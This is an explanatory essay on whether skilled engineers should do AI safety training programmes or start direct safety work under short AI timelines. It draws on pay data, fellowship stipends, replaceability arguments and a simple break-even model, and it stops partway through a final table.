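# Training programmes or direct work: how skilled engineers should spend their time in AI safety if AI timelines are short

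## The argument and the terms it uses

AI safety is the field that aims to reduce the risks of AI, which range from criminals misusing a model to people losing control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of the work is engineering, such as building tests, running experiments and maintaining code. Courses, bootcamps and fellowships prepare newcomers for this work. People disagree about whether a skilled engineer should take one of these programmes or start working directly, because many people in the field expect very powerful AI within a few years, and months of training would use up some of that time.

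*AI timelines* are a person's probabilities for when AI will reach a given level of capability. The level is often *transformative AI*, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, for instance by doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Someone with *short timelines* thinks transformative AI is likely within about five years. *Direct work* is work on AI safety itself, rather than preparation for it. A *training programme* is any organised course, bootcamp or fellowship that prepares people for direct work.

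### The argument in premises

The case for skipping the programme runs like this:

1. Engineers who are both highly skilled and mission-aligned are scarce. ("Mission-aligned" means that they share an organisation's aim of reducing risks from AI. It has nothing to do with the alignment of AI systems, which is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people intend.)
2. Their time is costly. Its price is an *opportunity cost*, the value of the best thing they give up by spending it one way and not another.
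3. Training delays their contribution.
4. If timelines are short, the delay takes a large share of the time left.
5. So such a person may do better to start safety work at once.

The conclusion depends on the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened otherwise. An engineer who skips a bootcamp and then spends six months on failed applications has saved no time. Training may also make a person useful enough to make up for the delay. The *break-even multiplier* is how many times more useful per year they would have to become for that to happen.

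Evidence for the scarcity comes mostly from organisations that hire and from the people who advise them. Benjamin Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026) in an interview that METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has about 30 potentially high-value projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. Yet the Anthropic Fellows Program accepts only around 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, according to a forum guide cited in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). Organisations can be short of staff despite having many applicants if they want something rarer than coding skill. Rodriguez, in *It's still up to us in 2027*, an appeal from the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes it as the ability to do good self-directed work together with an existing understanding of the field. This is a problem for the argument, because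 a strong engineer from outside the field has only part of that combination, and courses teach the missing part.

### Who has argued this way

The simplest form of the argument is a rule of thumb from the community's online forums that people should give much less weight to any activity whose benefits would come after they expect transformative AI to arrive. By this rule, someone who expects it in seven years should not spend six of them building credentials in a job that does little good.

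A master's student at the University of Amsterdam applied the rule to a real choice in *How should my timelines influence my career choice?*. The student saw a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence within 15 years, and had planned on a PhD of four to five years and then a research post at a safety organisation. Engineering looked quicker, but the student thought the answer depended on two comparisons. The first was between the value of an engineer a year from now and that of a researcher in five or six years. The second was between their value in the years just before human-level AI, a period that others call *crunch time*, when some expect safety work to matter most. The student also considered personal fit, since they enjoyed research more and suspected that rival applicants for engineering jobs could code better.

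*Stop Applying And Get To Work*, a forum post from late 2025, argued against even applying for programmes. Its author had spent most of the first seven months of a career change applying for jobs and fellowships, and concluded that repeated applying makes people better at signalling competence than at being competent. The author instead recommended finding people already working on an important problem and offering them specific help, but only for readers who have short timelines, keep failing to get a position, can motivate themselves and have savings to live on.

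By November 2026, timelines had become much shorter. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 and argued that most non-technical people in AI safety are following plans unlikely to produce results within six to twelve months. Rodriguez used a calculation from Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at the funder Coefficient Giving (which also funds 80,000 Hours). If switching into AI safety takes three months, a year leaves nine months of useful work, and one month of hesitation loses more than 10% of that.

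Rodriguez still sends her listeners to online courses, such as those of the non-profit BlueDot, and tells them to write and to build side projects that an employer can look at. Zabel's three months include learning the field. So even this very urgent version of the argument allows a short course, but it rules out preparation that lasts for years or starts next spring.

The main replies take a sentence each:

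- There may be no safety job to start, and the author of *Stop Applying And Get To Work* found "entry-level" positions practically closed to entry-level people.
- Mentors are scarce, so a newcomer who starts alone may get little guidance.
- Most programmes last weeks or months, which is a modest part of even a five-year timeline.
- Nobody knows the date, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* for planning across a wide range of them.

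An older objection, from the blog Cold Takes, is that it's bad to rush into an AI job that is a mediocre fit, and better to stay out and build skills until a great fit comes up. That advice depends on having time to wait, which people with short timelines believe they don't have.

### What safety engineers and researchers do

Researchers choose questions, design experiments and interpret the results. Engineers build the software for those experiments, including code that trains or alters a model, environments for testing how it behaves, and tools for sorting through thousands of its outputs. Many people do both kinds of work under the title of research engineer.

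The argument depends more on how much preparation each role needs than on its duties. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, a strong software engineer could apply now for roles contributing to empirical research, even without a background in machine learning, although that helps. Someone who could get into a top-ten machine learning PhD programme would be on track to lead research by taking it. People with very strong mathematics or theoretical computer science are likely to suit theoretical alignment work. The case for starting at once is therefore strongest for people who would contribute to somebody else's research agenda, and applies much less to those who hope to set one.

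MATS, the largest mentored programme, describes the people the field needs as *Iterators*, who run experiments within an agenda; *Connectors*, who create new agendas; and *Amplifiers*, who manage others and increase their output. Ryan Kidd, its co-executive director, told the podcast Into AI Safety that recruiting Amplifiers offers the easiest gains in building the field. An engineer who has run teams might reasonably aim for an Amplifier role rather than a junior research post.

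Timelines also affect which projects look urgent. For technical people outside the AI companies, Jurkovic favours measuring how fast AI is progressing and what share of AI research AI now does, along with investigations of incidents and misalignment by assessors who work inside the companies. He still wants some people to work on alignment and control, in case superintelligence does come soon. Engineers can do much of this work, and it can produce results within months.

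### The kinds of programme

A reading course is the least demanding kind of training programme. Participants read set texts and discuss them, usually for a few hours a week over some weeks, and can keep their jobs. A bootcamp teaches technical skills full-time. In a fellowship, participants do a research project under a mentor, usually for some months and with a stipend. Applicants generally choose from lists of mentors and projects. Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* collects such lists from MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp and sorts them by theme. A PhD takes the longest and leads to a research career more than to an engineering one.

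The lengths in the table come from cleverhack, except for the PhD's, which comes from the Amsterdam student. Each share is the option's length divided by the time remaining if transformative AI were one year or five years away.

| Programme | Kind | Length | Share of one year | Share of five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | Bootcamp | 4–5 weeks | 8–10% | about 2% |
| ERA | Fellowship | 10 weeks | 19% | 4% |
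| MATS | Fellowship | 12 weeks | 23% | 5% |
| LASR Labs | Fellowship | 13 weeks | 25% | 5% |
| Astra | Fellowship | 5 months | 42% | 8% |
| PhD | Degree | 4–5 years | all of it | 80–100% |

With five years left, the difference in time between doing ARENA and doing a PhD is much larger than the difference between doing ARENA and doing no programme at all. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* includes the advice that a PhD is sometimes worth starting but not finishing.

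Several programmes also mix training with direct work. MATS offers an extension of six to twelve months after its twelve-week programme and, separately, a salaried residency of six to 24 months for researchers with their own agendas. Anthropic runs a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. Not all of this time counts as delay, because a fellow who produces a useful paper in week ten has already done some direct work.

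The table understates the delay in another way, because programmes start on fixed dates. MATS closed applications for its winter 2027 cohort on 6 September 2026, and the cohort starts on 19 January, more than four months later. LASR closed its winter round on 20 September, and its next cohort runs from June to September 2027. An engineer who decided in November 2026 to do LASR would finish about ten months later, for thirteen weeks of training. While waiting, an engineer can work through ARENA's public curriculum alone, keep a job or help on a project. But for those who would otherwise start safety work that week, the wait for a cohort matters more than the length of the course.

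### How short the timelines are

Forecasters give very different dates, partly because they are predicting different events. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger thezvi, distinguishes between the arrival of a system with particular abilities, the moment when AI takes over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. A safety engineer would mainly want to know the date of the last, which hardly anyone forecasts directly.

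The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest forecasts, and they shortened during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again.

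On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human team without AI. Lifland's own median for this had previously been about 2030. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

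Their biggest single reason was a report that METR released on 5 November. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. Lifland and colleagues also concede that even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. They adjusted the model to fit the finding and used it as one source of their new dates, which range from February 2027 to mid-2028 depending on the method.

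Others have shifted their views less. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam disputes the trend lines themselves, using internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI completes in real work. At OpenAI, the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's benchmark would predict. This data is closer to ordinary work than a benchmark is, but it includes little or nothing from Anthropic, the company that METR examined.

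Career advisers have worked with a much wider range of timelines. In his interview with Qureshi, recorded in May 2026, before the METR report, Todd set out three scenarios for when AI will outperform humans at most tasks. In the shortest, this happens by 2029, and in the longest, AI progress plateaus for decades. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who gave a 60% chance that AI research is automated by the end of 2028. Even after the report, Mother Jones found that most people who fear extreme risks from AI expect them in a few years rather than a few months.

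The training pauses of 2026 have not pushed the forecasts later. OpenAI halted its biggest training run for a few weeks, according to Rodriguez in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier afterwards.

For somebody choosing a three-month course, the median date is less useful than the *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that transformative AI arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. That chance is hard to estimate because forecasts vary widely. A fellow in LASR's next cohort would finish in September 2027. One of the AI Futures Project's simpler extrapolations puts the arrival of the Superhuman AI Researcher in July or September of that year, while in the longest of Todd's scenarios the same fellow would have decades to work. thezvi rejects any plan that needs more time than the short forecasts allow, and any plan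 that has no fallback if the crucial events don't happen by the end of 2027.

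## What an engineer's time costs, in money and in work not done

People who call an engineer's time expensive may mean any of three things. *Forgone pay* is the salary the engineer doesn't earn during a programme. *Programme spending* is what funders pay for stipends, housing, computing and staff. *Lost safety work* is whatever the engineer would otherwise have done in those weeks to reduce risks from AI. The case for starting direct work at once depends on lost safety work, which nobody can look up. Salaries are public but are a poor measure of it, because a well-paid engineer may have been doing no safety work at all.

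### What safety engineers earn

Anthropic offers $350,000 to $500,000 a year for two kinds of safety work. Anthropic's *ML/Research Engineer, Safeguards* (2025), which the company updated in August 2026, is for engineers with at least four years' experience who would build systems to detect misuse of its models. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for people who would run experiments on the risks of future models, with equity on top of the salary. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Engineer, Safeguards Evals* (2026) lists a salary of $320,000. Serendipath's *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs* (2026), a job site's copy of another Anthropic posting, lists a range that reaches $850,000. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offers $295,000 to $445,000 plus equity.

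Pay varies far more among nonprofits. METR (2026) offered $285,548 to $428,581 for an engineer to run the cloud systems behind its tests. METR's *Member of Technical Staff Research* lists $250,000 to $450,000 for researchers, and METR is open to paying "much higher" for exceptional people. The 80,000 Hours job board lists a researcher's post at Redwood Research, a small nonprofit that studies misalignment, at $350,000 to $850,000. Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Scientist* lists $140,000 to $200,000, and FAR.AI's *Research Lead* lists $170,000 to $270,000 for building and leading a team.

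British public bodies pay less. In April 2026 AISI, the government's AI Security Institute, advertised for a research engineer at £85,000 to £135,000. AISI's *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist* listed a wider range, £65,000 to £145,000. These totals combine a base salary with what AISI calls a "technical talent allowance". The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) listed £45,505 to £51,241 for similar work in the same city, which is less than half the midpoint of either AISI range.

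Twelve weeks' salary is about $32,000 at the bottom of the Center for AI Safety's pay range and about $115,000 at the top of Anthropic's usual range.

### Stipends and forgone pay

Fellowships replace part of a salary. In summer 2026, MATS paid its fellows $15,000 over twelve weeks, gave them $12,000 for computing and covered their housing, meals and travel. MATS shortened its autumn fellowship to ten weeks and paid $5,000 a month, or about $11,500 in all. It also raised each fellow's computing budget to $8,000 a month, which is now more than the stipend.

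The Anthropic Fellows Program pays much better. Anthropic set the stipend for its 2026 cohorts at $3,850 a week for four months of full-time research, with roughly $15,000 a month for computing. The stipend totals a little over $65,000, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. The January 2027 cohort has the same length and computing budget, but Anthropic refers applicants to the job description for the stipend. The University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program* still listed $3,850 a week in July 2026.

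Suppose an engineer earns $300,000 a year. Twelve weeks are 12/52 of a year, so the forgone pay is about $69,000, and the MATS summer stipend reduces it to about $54,000. An engineer on $170,000, the middle of the Center for AI Safety's range, forgoes about $39,000 over the same weeks, or $24,000 after the stipend. The same calculation for the other two fellowships gives these net results:

| Salary | MATS, summer (12 weeks) | MATS, autumn (10 weeks) | Anthropic Fellows (4 months) |
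|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | loses $54,000 | loses $46,000 | loses $33,000 |
| $170,000 | loses $24,000 | loses $21,000 | gains $10,000 |

The Anthropic fellowship lasts longest and yet costs these engineers least, because its stipend is equivalent to a salary of about $200,000 a year.

All of these figures are before tax. The MATS fellowships cost less than the table suggests because housing and meals are free, but any fellowship costs more for someone who gives up equity at a technology company. Each idle week between leaving a $300,000 job and starting a programme costs another $5,800. About 75% of MATS fellows continue past the first twelve weeks into a funded extension of at least six months. Six more months away from a $300,000 job means another $150,000 in lost salary, before subtracting what MATS pays.

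The lost income is a personal sacrifice, which savings or a working partner may make bearable. It harms AI safety only if the engineer would have donated some of it to the field. An engineer who gives 30% of a $300,000 salary to safety organisations would donate about $21,000 less over twelve weeks without that salary.

### What funders spend

Each additional fellow costs MATS $40,800, according to Kidd, who gave the figure while raising money for its 2026 programmes. If the figure includes the summer stipend and computing budget, they account for $27,000 of it. As a marginal cost, it probably leaves out much of what MATS spends on staff and offices regardless of how many fellows it takes. It also predates the larger autumn computing budget.

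The stipend and four months of computing for one Anthropic fellow come to about $125,000, though Anthropic doesn't give a cost per fellow. That figure excludes workspace, benefits and the hours mentors spend on fellows instead of on their own safety work.

The stipend is easy to count twice when adding these costs, since it is an expense for the funder and income for the fellow. For the $300,000 engineer at MATS, the $54,000 in salary lost after subtracting the stipend plus the $40,800 that MATS spends comes to about $95,000. Using the full $69,000 in lost salary instead would overstate the total by the $15,000 stipend.

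### The safety work left undone

Lost safety work depends on the counterfactual, so it can be very different for engineers with the same salary. Imagine four of them, each on $300,000, who join the same twelve-week programme:

- An engineer at METR takes leave to attend. METR loses twelve weeks of that person's work.
- An engineer with an offer from METR asks to start after the programme. The loss is again up to twelve weeks, though METR might hire somebody else.
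- An engineer would otherwise have spent the time applying for safety jobs, with a one-in-four chance of having one for those weeks. The expected loss is three weeks.
- An engineer at a bank would otherwise have stayed there. No safety work is lost.

All four give up a salary or the chance of one, and the engineer at the bank certainly gives up the full $69,000. But when that engineer attends, the field loses only the place and the money that the programme could have given to another applicant. The argument for starting at once applies to the engineer with the offer, and also to the one at METR. It is much weaker for somebody who only wants a safety job. Vacancies come and go, and AISI's careers page has at times listed no technical research roles.

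Engineers who take a part-time programme such as TARA can keep their jobs, so they keep most of the pay they would lose on a full-time programme. Those already working in AI safety can also continue much of that work.

### How replaceable the engineer is

If an engineer puts off a job offer, the field may lose less than twelve weeks of work, because somebody else could do the job. How much less depends on the engineer's *replaceability*. The EA Forum, a website for effective altruism (a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers), defines this by comparing a person's impact in a role with that of the next most likely candidate. If that candidate would be almost as good, the engineer is highly replaceable.

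The standard example of replaceability is a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Without that surgeon, a colleague would have performed many of them, so the surgeon's true contribution is less than 100 lives. 80,000 Hours, the charity that popularised the example, later warned against relying on it. In *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), it apologised for having sometimes presented a misleadingly simple version, which may have discouraged people from taking high-impact jobs. A large impact is still large if replaceability halves it. Employers also sometimes find nobody else at the salary they offer, and when they do, the runner-up may be much weaker.

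How much the field gains when an engineer takes a job also depends on what the runner-up does next. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values* gives the example of a software developer at a charity, who by taking the job frees the next-best candidate for another post where she is the best applicant. If she finds such a post in AI safety, the field gains nearly a whole engineer, but if she gives up and returns to an ordinary technology job, it gains only the amount by which the person hired is better than she would have been. Acceptance rates in AI safety are so low that the second outcome must be common.

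When supervision is expensive, small differences in skill can greatly change how much value a hire adds. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* shows this with invented numbers. Each hire takes up management time worth $100,000 a year. One candidate produces work worth $150,000 and another $110,000. After the cost of management, the better candidate adds $50,000 and the other adds $10,000, a fivefold difference in value from output that is only 36% higher.

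An engineer who is easy to replace permanently may be almost impossible to replace for the length of a fellowship, so their work is delayed or falls to colleagues. METR's hiring process, for example, may include a code screen, take-home tests, several interviews and an in-person trial of about two days, according to its *Careers* page. Hardly any employer would go through that to cover a twelve-week gap.

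### What employers said a hire was worth

Several surveys have asked organisations to put a price on their hires. The answers are out of date, because the latest survey described here is from 2024 and pay has changed a good deal since then, but the questions distinguish the cases well.

In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 people at a meeting of effective altruism's leaders imagined a typical hiring round for a junior or senior post. They said how much money they would need to be indifferent about hiring their second choice instead of their first, and how much to be indifferent about leaving the post empty. A third question was about the movement as a whole. It asked how much money would make up for not gaining a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire. These were the average answers:

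| What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| The movement not gaining such a person | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

On these averages, an employer loses about a third as much by hiring its second choice as by leaving the post empty. That is roughly how an employer with a good runner-up compares with one that has to wait for the engineer to finish a course.

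The survey didn't specify how long the hire would stay, so suppose the value of filling a post is spread evenly over three years. Leaving it empty for twelve weeks would then cost about $21,000 for a junior hire and $112,000 for a senior one. This is only an illustration, but it suggests that seniority matters more than salary. An engineer earning $300,000 would lose $54,000 in pay after the MATS stipend, which is more than the estimated cost of a junior vacancy and about half that of a senior one.

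Programmes look like a bargain on the figures in the third row. At $40,800 for each additional fellow, the value that respondents placed on one junior recruit would pay for 50 MATS fellows. Assuming the respondents' valuations are right, the value gained would cover that spending if one fellow in 50 joined the movement because of the programme and turned out as valuable as a typical junior hire.

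The survey respondents may well have been wrong. They had 30 minutes for the whole survey, and some found these questions too difficult. Answers to each question typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few very high ones could pull up the average. The organisers had also chosen attendees for a focus on branding and funding decisions, and they weren't necessarily the people who hire safety engineers.

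An older survey asked a different question and produced larger figures. *Replaceability concerns and possible responses* reports that in 2018 about 25 organisations said how much money would compensate them if a typical recent hire had to stop working "for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Many gave figures in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and some in the millions. The question made no allowance for replacing the person, and it concerned someone the organisation had already found, trained and come to trust.

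80,000 Hours later advised people not to base career decisions on the results. It thought most respondents had answered after a couple of minutes' reflection and that mistakes were likely. It also pointed out that an organisation which raises money easily will demand a huge sum in exchange for an employee, mainly because it has little use for more money.

### Whether higher pay would find more people

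METR has tried paying more. A METR posting online in April 2025 offered $158,000 to $276,000, and the range for researchers is now $250,000 to $450,000, although the jobs may not be identical. METR now describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". It also offered a $21,000 referral bonus for its *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* role, while the Center for AI Safety offers $1,500. Yet in May 2026, Todd said that METR had far more promising projects than it could staff. The higher salaries haven't ended the shortage, though it might have been worse without them.

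A higher salary at METR adds someone to the field if it attracts the engineer at the bank. If METR instead outbids Redwood for an engineer, the field gains only if that engineer is more useful at METR.

Some jobs are easier than others to fill from outside the field. METR requires eight years' experience with cloud infrastructure for its cloud post and lists familiarity with AI safety only as nice to have, so it can recruit from the whole software industry, and a high salary should help. For alignment science, Anthropic looks for significant engineering experience, some experience of AI research and some familiarity with technical safety work. Far fewer people have all three, and in the short run employers can do little except bid against one another for them.

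Some limits on hiring have little to do with salary. Nonprofits have no equity to offer, so even if they match a company's base pay, their total compensation is lower. Some posts at AISI need security clearance, which usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK.

Over a longer period, money can also increase the number of qualified people by paying for their training. The tops of METR's old and new ranges differ by $174,000 a year. At Kidd's figure for the cost per fellow, that would pay for four more MATS fellows, if MATS could find mentors for them.

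## How much a programme must add to repay the time it takes

How much more useful a course must make an engineer depends on how long it delays their work and how much time is left before transformative AI. The simple model below gives a rough figure. It is illustrative and not based on any published study. It counts only safety work and ignores pay and programme spending.

### The break-even multiplier

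Suppose an untrained engineer who starts today does one unit of useful safety work a year, and the work stops mattering once transformative AI arrives. Training takes *d* years, during which the engineer does no useful safety work. Afterwards the engineer does *m* units a year.

If everybody knew that transformative AI would arrive in exactly *T* years, starting at once would yield *T* units of work. Training first would leave *T* − *d* years and yield *m* × (*T* − *d*) units. The two are equal when

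*m* = *T* / (*T* − *d*)

A twelve-week course takes 0.23 of a year. With two years left, the trained engineer has 1.77 years to work, so *m* is 2/1.77, or 1.13. To break even, the course has to make the engineer 13% more useful per year of work.

Nobody knows the date, so a second version assumes that transformative AI arrives at a constant hazard rate, λ. If λ is 0.5 a year, the average remaining wait is 1/λ, or two years, no matter how much time has already passed without it arriving. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *d* years is exp(−λ*d*), where exp means about 2.718 raised to the power in brackets.

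An engineer who starts now can expect 1/λ years of useful work. One who trains first has a chance of exp(−λ*d*) of finishing in time, and in that case can also expect 1/λ years of work, at *m* units a year. The two plans are equal when

*m* = exp(λ*d*)

The break-even multiplier is one divided by the chance of finishing the training before transformative AI arrives. The table gives both versions. "Never" means the training would take all the time left, or more.

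| Delay | Exactly 1 year left | Average wait 1 year (λ = 1) | Exactly 2 years left | Average wait 2 years (λ = 0.5) | Exactly 5 years left | Average wait 5 years (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 12 weeks | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 9 months | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.45 | 1.18 | 1.16 |
| 1 year | never | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.65 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
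| 4 years | never | 55 | never | 7.4 | 5.0 | 2.2 |

When a course is short compared with the wait, the two versions give nearly the same result. The course must make someone more useful by roughly its length divided by the average wait, which is about 12% for a twelve-week course and a two-year wait. Somebody choosing a twelve-week fellowship therefore needs only a rough estimate of the average wait and can ignore most of the argument about the forecast's exact shape.

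If the average wait for transformative AI is two years, a student has only a 13.5% chance of finishing a four-year PhD before it arrives, and must be 7.4 times as useful afterwards to repay the time. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* gives the usual length as three to seven years, depending on the country. At the same hazard rate, the required multiplier is 4.5 for a three-year PhD and 33 for a seven-year one. The post suggests direct work for people who want a PhD mainly to build skills or credibility.

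These figures underrate PhDs in one way, because they leave out the research that students do during the degree. If a student produces half as much useful work during the degree as they would have done in a job, the required gain halves, and the multiplier for four years falls from 7.4 to 4.2. That is still a large increase. Someone might become four times as useful by going from running other people's experiments to leading a research agenda, but probably not by getting better at running experiments.

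### How long the advantage lasts

The model also overstates the benefit of training, because it treats the trained engineer's lead as permanent even though the untrained engineer would be learning on the job. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* argues that companies and non-profits usually offer a team to learn from and more check-ins with a manager, though the quality of the mentor matters most.

Suppose a colleague who skipped the course would catch up within a year of its end, so the course has only that year to make up for the twelve weeks it took. With an average wait of two years, it must make the engineer 31% more useful during that year, compared with 12% if the advantage were permanent. Even with unlimited time, the required gain falls only to 23%, because the engineer must still make up twelve weeks of work in 52.

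A course that teaches what a new employee would learn in the first few months anyway is not worth the time, whether AI timelines are short or long. The advantage of taking a course should last longer for people who would otherwise study alone, because they have no colleagues to learn from.

### Which waiting counts

The delay in the formula is how much later an engineer would start useful work with the training than without it.

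An engineer who waits four months for a cohort, trains for three and then needs two more to find a job starts work after nine months. If they would have needed six months to find a job without the course, the course delays them by three months. At a hazard rate of 0.5, the multiplier is then 1.13. Counting all nine months as delay would give 1.45. With a known deadline of two years, the engineer would have 15 months of work left with the course and 18 without it, so the multiplier is 1.2.

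An engineer who could start a safety job this week but sits idle until the same cohort begins loses seven months of work, which raises the multiplier to 1.34. If they work at the job until the cohort begins, they lose only the three months of the course, and the multiplier falls back to 1.13.

Engineers who pause a job search to wait for a programme's answer also risk rejection. If the programme takes three months to decide and then runs for three months, and the hazard rate is still 0.5, it would have to make an engineer with a guaranteed place 1.28 times as useful to repay the time. If it accepts one applicant in ten, the other nine lose three months, and the programme would have to make an accepted engineer 2.6 times as useful for the plan to break even. Applying for jobs while waiting avoids most of this loss and takes only the hours spent on the applications.

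### The chance of getting a safety job

So far both engineers have been sure of a job eventually. Let *q* be the chance of getting one without training and *p* the chance with it. The expected amount of work is then proportional to *q* for the engineer who skips the course, and to *p* × *m* × exp(−λ*d*) for the one who takes it. Training pays if

*m* × *p*/*q* > exp(λ*d*)

A course that teaches nothing useful, so that *m* is 1, but raises the chance of a job from 25% to 50% gives a left-hand side of 2. That would justify a delay of almost 17 months if the average wait is two years, or eight months if it is one year. A twelve-week course would easily repay its time in both cases.

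For people who don't yet have a job offer, a course's moderate effect on their chance of being hired can outweigh a very large disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive. Cutting the average wait for transformative AI from five years to one raises the hurdle for a twelve-week course from 1.05 to 1.26. If an engineer has a 25% chance of a job, the course could offset this increase by raising that chance by about five more percentage points.

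For an engineer with a firm offer, *q* is already 1, so the course can't improve it. If the employer won't hold the post and the engineer has an 80% chance of finding an equally good one afterwards, the course has to make the engineer 1.4 times as useful to be worth taking, rather than 1.12 times.

Both chances are of getting a job at all. If the untrained engineer would certainly find one but take longer, the extra time is part of the delay, and including it in *q* as well would count it twice.

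Estimating *q* is hard. Someone who gives each application a 5% chance and sends twenty might calculate a 64% chance of at least one offer. That is too optimistic, according to *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated*, because applications aren't independent. A candidate whose skills don't suit the first job is less likely to suit the second.

The post models "Alice", a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who has saved enough to spend six months looking for a safety job. Each month of searching costs her in lost income and donations, but gives her some chance of landing a job she values more than her present one. The search is worthwhile if her chance of success per application is above a threshold. That threshold rises with the cost of searching and falls with the number of applications she can make and the value she places on the new job. It doesn't depend on how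 many months she has saved for.

*Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, an earlier version of the post, adds that discounting future benefits more steeply raises the threshold. A hazard rate has the same effect as a discount rate if the benefits of the job end when transformative AI arrives. Someone who discounts at 5% a year and adds a hazard rate of 0.5 needs a chance of success eleven times higher. Short timelines therefore weaken the case for both quitting a job to send out applications and taking long courses.

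The post advises Alice to apply for a few roles before leaving her job. It also advises her to apply for a grant to fund the transition and, if the grant is rejected, to treat that as evidence against going ahead. Applying for roles and grants would also help an engineer estimate *q* before spending twelve weeks on a course.

### Whose gain it is

Raising *p*, the chance of getting a job, helps the engineer more than it helps the field. If METR picks one applicant over another who is equally good because of a fellowship on their CV, the fellowship has raised that applicant's *p* without increasing the total amount of safety work done. An engineer who cares about that total should therefore give more weight to a programme's effect on *m* than to its effect on *p*.

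*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* works out how much a successful applicant adds under two assumptions about talent. If the best applicants are only moderately better than the rest, the person hired adds about as much as an average applicant would produce, however many people apply. If a few applicants are worth many times more than the others, the expected contribution of the person hired grows with the number of applicants, because beating thousands of people suggests rare ability. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth, and the post treats this as the main gap in career advice.

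Even if rare talent exists, too many people may apply. With one set of invented numbers, the post finds that the field would do best with about 11,600 applicants, but individuals would find it worthwhile to keep applying until there were more than 178,000. According to the post, this happens because another application costs Alice only about $690, while a failed attempt costs the public about $18,000 in lost benefits.

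Replaceability also lowers the break-even multiplier. Suppose that while the engineer trains, a runner-up does the job 80% as well. The field loses only a fifth of the engineer's output during those twelve weeks, because that fifth is all the engineer was adding beyond what the runner-up could do. If the engineer later takes a similar post with a similar runner-up, they need a gain of only about 2.5% to break even, compared with 12% in the simple model.

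### Ord's case for slower plans

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), the career advisers at 80,000 Hours asked readers, whatever cause they work on, to consider shortening their "impact-payoff horizons", the time before their work does any good. Ord replies in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) that people already working on AI risk may have shortened theirs too much.

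Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He applies this forecast to writing a book, which he expects to take about five years to plan, sell, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five. If the book would be useless once transformative AI arrives, its expected value is 80% of what it would be with no deadline. To match an alternative that has its effect immediately, the book only has to be 1.25 times as valuable before this discount.

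A career adviser made a similar estimate in early 2023 for people considering a PhD. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence would arrive after January 2029, and a 9% chance that it had already arrived by the question's definition. Excluding that 9%, a six-year delay kept 41/91 of a career's value, or 45%, so the PhD had to slightly more than double a person's impact. The adviser didn't trust the forecast much and thought personal fit would usually matter more.

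How much a programme must add depends heavily on which forecast one converts into a constant hazard rate. In the forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*, one reader who thinks most people should focus on short timelines put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at perhaps 50%. The table also uses the AI Futures Project's range for the automation of white-collar work. These forecasts are for different events, so the comparison is rough.

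| Forecast | Approximate hazard rate per year | Multiplier for 12 weeks | Multiplier for 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
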